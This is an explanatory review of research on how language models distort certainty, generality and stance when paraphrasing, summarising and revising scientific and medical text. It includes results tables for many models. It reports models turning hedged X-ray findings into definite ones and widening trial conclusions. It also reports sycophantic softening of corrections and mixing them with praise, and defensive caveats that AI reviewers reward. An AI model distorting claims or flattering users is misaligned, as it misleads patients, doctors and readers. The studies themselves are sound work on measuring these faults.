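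The tendency to strengthen claims was clearest where the source was cautious. Except for gpt-5.4-nano, the models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of scientific findings and weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already among the most certain. In the news rewrites, four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them when only the judge's "clearly" labels were counted.

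### Larger models

Belem and colleagues then ran bigger models from three of the families on two of the tasks, news rewriting and X-ray paraphrasing. They report the total share of changed rewrites and the share that became firmer. Subtracting the firmer share from the total gives the share that became weaker, which leads to a rather different conclusion from the headline result.

| Model | News: firmer | News: weaker | X-ray paraphrase: firmer | X-ray paraphrase: weaker |
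|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

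The full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1% of the news rewrites, making 15.1% firmer (about 60 sentences) and the other 31.0% weaker (about 123). But the same model strengthened X-ray sentences almost six times as often as it weakened them, so these shifts don't come from a fixed tendency of the model towards boldness or caution.

gpt-5.4-mini, which also served as the judge, weakened news more often than it strengthened it too. The SciBERT classifier found the same direction for that model, with 16.4% weaker and 10.8% firmer, so the result doesn't rest only on a GPT model marking its own family's work. The classifier's weakness in spotting increases could exaggerate the gap, though it found more strengthening than weakening for every other model it scored on news.

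Larger models did not always distort less. In the Claude family, larger models changed fewer news rewrites, almost entirely because they strengthened less often. In the GPT family, total distortion was nearly the same for the smallest and largest models. On X-ray paraphrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more sentences than it strengthened, while both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus did the reverse. By late 2026 all of these models have more capable successors, and these figures give little basis for predicting whether a successor would strengthen more often than it weakened.

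### Rewriting the same text again and again

People often run a text through a model more than once, for example to shorten it and then polish it. Belem and colleagues tested whether changes build up by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass, and the rates then levelled off. X-ray sentences kept getting firmer with each pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them firmer after one pass and 40% after five, and across the models the share made firmer grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first pass and the fifth. The share made weaker stayed flat, and it was below 15% for every model except Llama.

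One chain of rewrites began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). A later version said the effusions "may be present", and one after that said they "are present". Each change looks small, but the last version reports as a finding what the radiologist only raised as a possibility.

If each pass had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence and nothing reversed the change, about 67% of sentences would be firmer after five passes (1 − 0.8⁵). The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more prone to strengthening than others. Reversals were uncommon in Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-5.4-nano, the two models whose chains the study plotted sentence by sentence. X-ray sentences that had become firmer than the original tended to stay that way, while weakened ones were more likely to become firmer than the original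 later.

The X-ray sentences began with about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the other set, so they had more hedges to lose. This may explain the pattern, but the two sets differ in many other ways. Each chain used one model repeating one task. In a hospital, a report might pass through a summariser, an editor and a translator, each with different instructions, and the results could be better or worse.

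### Whole abstracts and reports

Because most people don't give a model one sentence at a time, Belem and colleagues repeated the test on 500 academic abstracts and on the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They chose abstracts from 2020 because people had almost certainly written them. Models paraphrased each abstract and separately summarised it in one sentence. They also paraphrased the X-ray findings and simplified them for patients.

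Depending on the model, 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims from abstracts changed in certainty. Claims became firmer 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they became weaker, a much larger imbalance than in single sentences. In the X-ray reports, only 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences changed, and Llama made sentences firmer about as often as it made them weaker.

These rates are per claim or per sentence, so the risk to a whole document is higher. If each sentence in a six-sentence report has an independent 5% chance of changing, about a quarter of such reports will contain at least one change. The rates also exclude claims the model dropped. If a summary omits a heavily hedged secondary finding, there is no matching claim to compare, even though the summary as a whole may now sound surer than the abstract.

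The evidence is weaker than for single sentences because nobody tested the document-level judge against independent human ratings. For abstracts, where the lean is strongest, the researchers also lacked a set of constructed pairs like the one they used to refine the X-ray instructions. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 11 to 1, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

### Summaries that widen the claim

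A summary can keep every "may" and still claim too much by applying a result to more people than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this kind of strengthening in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Four were older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The source texts were 100 abstracts from general science journals, 100 abstracts from medical journals and 100 full-length clinical papers.

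Two experts marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one of three things:

- A generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "some" or "75%" attached. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- A result in the present tense. "Coffee did not increase extra heartbeats" describes the people in a study, while "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" sounds like a standing fact.
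- A recommendation, such as going from "patients benefit from this therapy" to "this therapy should be recommended".

As a check, a third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high (κ between 0.79 and 0.95), far better than when people rate certainty, probably because tense and missing quantifiers are visible in the text.

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. After a plain request for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but was 19 for Claude 2. The models had much less room to widen the conclusions of the general science abstracts, since 88 of those 100 were already generalised.

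The newer models rarely made the reverse error of narrowing a general conclusion. ChatGPT-4o did this with 3 medical abstracts, but it generalised the restricted conclusions of 48. Claude 2, tested on all 200 abstracts, generalised 10 and narrowed 13, so its errors had no clear direction.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o, but on the same medical abstracts and with the same plain prompt, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 50. The paper also lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that differed significantly from the abstracts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that did not, although their estimated effects are almost the same. Their p-values are 0.047 and 0.064, and neither meets the paper's own corrected threshold of 0.025.

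### Almost five times the odds

Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of the 100 clinical papers with expert summaries of the same papers from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the papers in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

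The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a probability of about 55%. The figure also combines models with very different results. The paper's regression coefficients imply about 2 times the human odds for GPT-4 Turbo when developers called it directly, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek.

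Doctors writing for other doctors are a demanding comparison group, because writers such as university press officers have more reason to make a result sound broad. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that such writers might have generalised more often than the doctors did.

How serious the difference is depends heavily on how much one thinks verb tense matters. A generic is a present-tense claim, so a summary can hardly count as newly generalised unless its tense has shifted. In the published breakdown for the older models, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number of shifts from past to present in every row. Some of these shifts look harmless. Many careful writers would make the change in one counted example, where bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer becomes "is associated" and the summary still says "in adults with obesity".

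Other cases are worse. A trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor could act on this summary, which omits the doses and the time limit and adds a general claim of safety.

Many of the over-general summaries did contain hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so a certainty score could miss them.

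All ten models are old by late 2026, so the rankings shouldn't guide the choice of a current product. The abstract experiment by Belem and colleagues is a partial check on newer models because it also involved summaries of research, but it measured certainty rather than scope. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided result of the five models in that experiment, with 21.0% of claims firmer and under 2% weaker, although earlier Claude models had been the most faithful in the 2025 study. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generic statements. It raises the possibility that chatbots summarise findings in ways the scientists who made them would consider too broad, but it didn't repeat the summary experiment.

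### Instructions and settings that might help

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion roughly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of generalised summaries of medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, while it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step, which had helped with other tasks in earlier research, made no significant difference overall.

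Belem and colleagues had more success by adding three instructions one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together these cut distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced firmer and weaker rewrites about equally, and only the third made the two roughly equally common.

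In the paraphrase task, the shares of claims made firmer and weaker became nearly equal, mostly because fewer claims were made firmer. The firmer share fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the weaker share fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. Some of the remaining distortion is noise from the judge, though probably not most of it.

The two studies' results may differ because their instructions named different things. "Inaccuracies" is vague, and a present-tense summary of a sound trial isn't inaccurate by ordinary standards, whereas "the degree of certainty" names the property the researchers were measuring. An equally specific request, such as "keep the past tense and say who was studied", might reduce over-generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in a past-tense rule but did not test one.

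The studies also conflict over temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, a method called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at 0 than at 0.7, and advise using the lower setting for important work. In the sentence experiments by Belem and colleagues, greedy decoding raised distortion by 9% to 20% compared with ordinary sampling, and most of the extra changes made claims firmer. Llama 3.3 had the largest increase.

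The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results could be right. A low temperature might keep a summary closer to the tense of its source while also favouring the most common verb, which is more often "is" than "may be". Nobody has tested that explanation here, and there is not yet a good reason to recommend temperature 0 as a general fix.

### What people do to the same kind of claim

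University press offices were strengthening scientists' claims long before chatbots. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Of the relevant releases, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did. A third made stronger causal claims than the paper did from correlational data, and 36% of those on animals, cells or simulations made stronger claims about humans than the paper did.

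When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study could not show that the releases caused the exaggeration, but that is a reasonable guess when journalists have little time.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They found that 27% of press releases and 49% of news stories used stronger causal wording than the research paper. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held again for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice, perhaps because the coding treated any new advice as exaggeration, including a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate.

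Human habits can also change. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original study had drawn wide attention. The share that overstated a correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%. With 98 releases in the analysis, the drop could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

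That paper used a simpler scale than the original study because readers don't consistently rank "might cause" above "linked to" or "associated with". On a similar scale, the overstatement rate for the original 2011 releases fell from 33% to 19%. Researchers who count every step between near-synonyms, including those who study models, will find a lot of exaggeration that readers may not notice.

About 40% of the correlational papers in the 2020 analysis made causal claims themselves, so even a faithful summary of those claims could mislead.

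### Are models only copying journalists?

Models learn from huge amounts of news, and Belem and colleagues asked for prose in the style of a newspaper. The distortion may therefore be an accurate imitation of how journalists write rather than a separate problem with models.

The objection depends on science journalists generally making findings sound more certain, and the evidence on this is mixed. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with the same findings in news stories. The news versions were less certain on average, even after controls for field, journal and sentence length. Journalists often replaced exact figures with looser ones such as "roughly half", though they also tended to leave out the scientists' expressions of doubt. The matching relied on shared words, so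 it may have missed the stories that changed a finding most.

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Wührl, Wright and colleagues asked people with relevant degrees to rate 800 scientific findings, each paired with a report of it from news or Twitter. Certainty differed in 60% of pairs, rising in about 33% and falling in about 27%. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of cases and less general in 28.5%. So people seem to err in both directions, but more often towards the stronger claim. Raters agreed only weakly and scored the two texts separately, so some of the apparent changes must be rating noise.

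Noise is a good reason not to compare that 60% with the models' rates. Belem and colleagues instead ran their own judge on news sentences journalists had written about the same 397 findings. The judge marked a change in certainty in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites, depending on the model.

The comparison is probably biased in the journalists' favor. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match in content. That filter would tend to remove news sentences that differed greatly from the paper, and the models' rewrites were not filtered this way. The journalists could also spread their caveats over a whole article, while the models had one sentence.

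Other results are harder to attribute to news style. Models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of scientific findings when the prompt asked for a paraphrase and didn't mention news. They also strengthened hedged sentences about X-rays, a subject newspapers rarely cover. In the summary study, the prompts didn't ask the models to act as journalists, yet the models still generalised far more often than the *NEJM Journal Watch* writers.

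Copying journalists therefore explains only some of the distortion. Claude and Gemini strengthen claims much more in news than in paraphrase, and phrases like "Researchers have discovered" clearly come from the genre. These models may be imitating a stereotype of science news that is bolder than most real science news. But GPT-5.4, given the same newspaper prompt, weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them, so the genre doesn't affect every model the same way. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give journalists and models the same findings, instructions and one-sentence limit.

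## Revision experiments in which authors' claims are weakened

When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it weakened them about twice as often as it strengthened them. Liao and colleagues found a similar tendency when they had twelve models revise paragraphs from computer science papers for peer review. Newer GPT versions generally weakened more of the authors' claims than older ones, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest, also retracted some claims.

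### Twelve models and 77 paragraphs

The 77 paragraphs came from 20 peer-reviewed papers that first appeared online between March 2019 and November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no author had a chatbot's help. Each paragraph compared the work with earlier research, listed the paper's contributions, analysed results, or discussed what the results meant. Eight of the twelve models were versions of GPT, and the other four, from other developers, served as controls.

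The coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed 482 claims in the originals and tracked what happened to each one. Claims counted as softened include those that a rewrite limited to the tested settings.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors (original) | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
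| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

Softening increased gradually across the GPT series, but retraction rose sharply only with GPT-6 Astra, which retracted 38 of the 482 claims. No earlier GPT version retracted more than 3, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 2. GPT-6 Astra's retractions were most noticeable in paragraphs that analyse results, where about 40% of its rewrites retracted at least one claim.

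One of the papers describes ACML, a method that lets AI agents cooperate while sending fewer messages. Its authors wrote that their results "imply that ACML is a general model". In GPT-6 Astra's version, the findings "do not establish general applicability", and nothing in the new paragraph indicates that the authors had claimed generality.

About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's ungrounded qualifications were statements about what the evidence does not show. Many took the form of a contrast. In a paragraph about simultaneous translation, for example, the model described the threshold for starting to translate as a criterion "rather than a guarantee that sufficient information has been received". OpenAI may have noticed something similar, as its guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, suggests a prompt that bans "vague qualifiers" and unprompted contrasts of the form "X, not Y", among other habits of style.

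Among the GPT models, only GPT-5.1 and later versions used high reasoning effort, which makes a model work through a problem at length before it answers. This might explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, but it can't easily explain the rise in softened claims from 15% with GPT-5.1 to 38% with GPT-6 Astra, because both used high effort.

In this experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking, Anthropic's comparable setting. In another test, with thinking on and nearly the same request, it softened 15% of claims and retracted 0.2%, while GPT-6 Astra softened 33% and retracted 6.0%. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't depend on the setting.

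The finding that GPT-6 Astra softened the most claims is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two other models that coded a sample of the rewrites also found the most softened claims in GPT-6 Astra's text, though for one of them the margin was small. Each rewriting model produced only one version of each paragraph, and all the papers were in English and from one field. Biologists and historians hedge differently, and nobody has repeated the test on their prose.

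### Writing from a list of results

Liao and colleagues also tested whether the tendency appears when there is no author to contradict. For 16 of the papers, another model prepared an evidence sheet that listed the method, the set-up and the reported results, including those where a rival method did better, but left out the authors' interpretations. The twelve models then wrote new paragraphs from the sheet, in response to a request that named a top conference but did not mention review.

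GPT-6 Astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications. Its discussion paragraphs contained 0.98 per 100 words, with at least one in every paragraph, while no other model exceeded 0.22. GPT-5.5 had reached 0.32 when rewriting discussion paragraphs but fell to 0.09 here. The rate therefore seems to depend on a request to revise for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-6 Astra.

The authors' discussion paragraphs scored 0.38, higher than every model except GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is unfair to the authors because they knew about limitations that were not on the sheet, and the coder counted these as ungrounded.

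### Nine ways of asking

Small changes in the request made a large difference. Liao and colleagues put the rewriting task in nine versions, all of which forbade new results, numbers and citations. These are the figures for GPT-6 Astra:

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
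| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under review by harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the twelve models added ungrounded qualifications. Their versions contained 0.02 to 0.06 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. An author who only wants better English can apparently get it without extra caveats, although a few claims may still come out softer.

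Asking for scientific accuracy alone produced most of the effect. GPT-6 Astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in response to that request, compared with 0.77 in a fresh run of the peer-review request. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also added about as many for accuracy as for review, but far fewer than GPT-6 Astra for either request. When asked to match each claim to the evidence, GPT-6 Astra softened just as many claims as when asked for accuracy, but it added fewer qualifications (0.39 per 100 words) and retracted about half as many claims, perhaps because this request permits keeping a strong claim as much as weakening one.

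Models weakened claims most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added qualifications in response to this request. For GPT-6 Astra, retractions rose by more than half compared with the plain peer-review request, while softening stayed at 33%. A request to maximise the chances of acceptance had a much weaker effect, although the stakes were the same, so the models seem to respond to the prospect of specific criticism.

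A request like this might produce caveats because the model isn't allowed to add results. If a reviewer would object that a comparison is missing, an author can run it, but the model can only admit the gap or narrow the claim. A human editor under the same restriction might do the same. Liao and colleagues compared the rewrites with the authors' originals, not with revisions by people given the same request, so how much of the caution is specific to models remains unknown. The instructions can't explain all of the added caution, because Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same ones and retracted at most 1.1% of claims.

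### Three rounds of self-review

In a further test, each model acted as a peer reviewer, listed the paragraph's main weaknesses, and revised the text to address them. It then repeated this twice on its own output. Each model was told that no new experiments were possible.

| Model | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Ungrounded qualifications per paragraph after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
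| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 2.2 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never retracted a claim in a single rewrite, but often did so when they had a list of criticisms to answer. In one paper, the authors wrote that "this network has better stability properties". A revision replaced this with "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

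GPT-6 Astra's retraction rate fell after the first round, while the share of claims missing from its text rose from 8% to 30%. A missing claim can't count as retracted, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model restored the authors' claims. Liao and colleagues read twelve such omissions from the four models' later rounds. About a third were defensive, and about half occurred because the model had turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope.

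By the third round the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When models only polished the text three times, the paragraphs did not grow comparably.

The procedure made more qualifications almost certain, because the model was instructed to act on its own review and the coder counted any doubt from that review as ungrounded. The difference in retractions is more informative, because Claude Opus 5.5 went through the same steps and retracted far fewer claims than the GPT versions did.

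### Correcting the authors or anticipating a critic

The authors may have overclaimed, in which case GPT-6 Astra was right to weaken their claims. If this correction explanation holds, the model should weaken overstated claims and leave well-supported ones alone. The defence explanation is that the model writes for an imagined critic and adds caveats to make the text harder to attack. If that holds, the caveats should depend on whether the request brings criticism to mind, and many of them should be of no use to a careful reader.

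Two PhD students tested this by reading the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each rewrite. They looked at what GPT-6 Astra did to 58 claims when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students thought it had changed 48 of them. They agreed that 28 of those changes were warranted and that 10 were unnecessary. They disagreed or chose another answer on the remaining 10.

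The pattern behind those totals fits correction rather well:

- All 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted were warranted.
- All 4 changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary.
- Of 15 changes to explanations of why a result occurred, both students found 6 warranted and 4 unnecessary.

The two students agreed that 18 changes were outright retractions. They judged 13 of these warranted and only 1 unnecessary. None of the 18 retracted a claim that both students thought the paper supported.

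The added qualifications did much worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. "Redundant" meant that the sentence was not false but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the original had already limited the claim.

Correction seems to explain most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions, and defence against criticism seems to explain most of its added caveats. But the model added most of the same caveats when asked for accuracy, so the expected critic need not be a reviewer.

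The evidence that softening corrects mistakes is also limited. Most of the 58 claims were included because the coder had marked them as retracted. GPT-6 Astra softened roughly 160 other claims under the same request, but the students saw few of those, so we still don't know whether ordinary softening usually corrects a mistake. The students' figures for added qualifications don't reliably estimate the overall rate either, because the sample contained fixed numbers of each type.

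### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the paragraphs from 1 to 10 as if reviewing for a conference. They preferred the versions written to address a reviewer's concerns over the versions that were only polished. The overall score rose by 1.22 points for GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, 1.29 for GPT-5.5's, 0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5.5's. The AI reviewers complained less often that GPT-6 Astra had overclaimed and more often that it was too cautious, but they still gave its paragraphs higher scores.

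A preference for the revised versions can be reasonable, because the scoring instructions asked whether the claims matched the evidence, and an accurate correction should earn points. To measure the effect of the ungrounded qualifications, Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 delete only those from 144 of the revised versions. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.95) and soundness scores by 1.12.

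The AI reviewers evidently gave credit for sentences that were mostly redundant, judging by the students' sample. Length may account for some of the drop, though. Scores fell by 0.41 where the deletion removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 where it removed more than 23%. The researchers did not test how much of the loss came from shortening alone by deleting the same amount of other text.

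Four senior PhD students in computer science reacted differently when they read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, half in the polished version and half in the version for reviewers, without knowing how the texts were produced.

| Average rating | Polished | Written for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Main claim easy to identify (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
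| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers differed most plainly from human readers on clarity. Claude Sonnet 5 raised GPT-6 Astra's clarity score from 5.35 to 6.96 for the versions that people found harder to read.

Four readers are too few to represent researchers in general. They also answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra effort had no detectable effect on what they understood. They never saw the trimmed paragraphs, so their ratings reflect every difference between the two versions, not just the caveats. Making the authors seem less certain would be a good outcome where the original had claimed too much.

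### Whether AI review would reinforce the habit

The disagreement between AI reviewers and people could create a feedback loop. When authors ask a model to prepare a paper for review, the model adds qualifications. If AI reviewers then score the paper higher, authors have a reason to keep the qualifications, and developers who rely on such scores have a reason to train models to add them. Papers would become harder for people to read, even if no one intended that.

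Liao and colleagues tested two steps in this process: models add the caveats, and AI reviewers reward them. They did not follow a paper through real peer review or train a model on the scores. They also did not have the AI reviewers score the authors' original paragraphs, so the rewrites may not score higher than the originals.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a hedged style, under instructions not to change the scientific content. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

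All six reviewer models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7, although ties were common. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21.0% of papers would have been accepted only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged version. Every reviewer also scored the hedged papers below the originals. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues inserted hedges into the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested.

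The two experiments used different kinds of caution, which may be why they disagree. Macharla Vasu's hedged style uses phrases such as "appears to" and "would seem", which make a writer sound unsure without naming a problem. The caveats in Liao's study more often state a specific conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, and a reviewer checking for overclaiming might well reward that. Liao's reviewers also saw one paragraph at a time, whereas Macharla Vasu's read the main text of the paper. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of caution on the same reviewers, so it isn't clear whether a shift to AI review would make papers more defensive or more boastful.

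### Too much hedging in direct answers

When a user asks a question without supplying a text, there is no author's claim to weaken, so excess hedging has to be measured against something else. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with human advice. They gave eight models 3,027 personal questions about matters such as relationships and loneliness, and had GPT-4o label the replies. On average, 87% of the models' answers used indirect language (hedges and tentative suggestions in place of direct advice), compared with 20% of the human answers.

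The gap is very large, but the models date from the time of GPT-4o, and the human answers are not a gold standard. One person answered a question about a troubled relationship with "End it". A model that offers a few options may serve the questioner better than a blunt stranger who knows only a few sentences about the situation.

Language models hedge far more on contested questions than on simple facts. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a study by a high-school student, collected 900 answers from three small models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their hedging from 0 to 4. Asked plainly, the models averaged 1.59 on questions of opinion and 0.07 on factual ones such as who wrote *Hamlet*. On the opinion questions, the average rose to 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats and fell to 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer. The size of this swing is unsurprising, since the prompts practically specified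 how much to hedge, but it means that a measurement of a model's hedging is hard to interpret without the wording of the prompt.

False statements are a firmer test of softening, because the evidence makes a soft answer hard to justify. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In one set of prompts, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms about a statement that happened to be false. In another, a professor asked for papers about it.

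The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their answers. They typically called the statement wrong outright in fewer than half of those answers and used indirect phrases in the rest, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all answers, they mixed an objection with praise or agreement. They refuted the statements outright more often when asked directly whether the statements were true, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of the softness. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labeled the answers, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of native speakers in each language (κ from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English).

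OpenAI cut caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant after feedback that the previous version could feel "overly cautious". Cutting caveats helps only if the useful ones remain, and models often omit a hedge where one would help. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a user could not safely trust an answer just because it had no hedge.

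## Experiments on opinion and emotion in edited and summarised text

A model can keep every hedge in a text and still change which side the text takes, or how its author seems to feel. Experiments on these changes appear to conflict. In some, models make opinions more neutral or feelings milder. In others, the edited text contains more emotional words, or its opinions shift towards one side.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found more neutrality in an experiment where people wrote essays with a chatbot's help, and more emotional wording in another where models edited essays that students had already written.

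### Neutral essays about money

For the first experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 of them to a control group without a chatbot. The other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, however they liked.

The researchers classed 28 of the 55 participants as light users because these participants said the model had written less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. They mostly asked the model for arguments or advice, and twelve people refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

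GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

Abdulhai and colleagues call their study a randomised controlled trial, but they randomised only access to the model. Participants chose whether to use it heavily. Someone with no strong view about money might be more willing to let a model write the essay, and also more likely to write a neutral one unaided. The questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not views about money, so there is no way to check this.

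A fair test of the model's effect would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase for the whole group would be about 34%, half the headline figure. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

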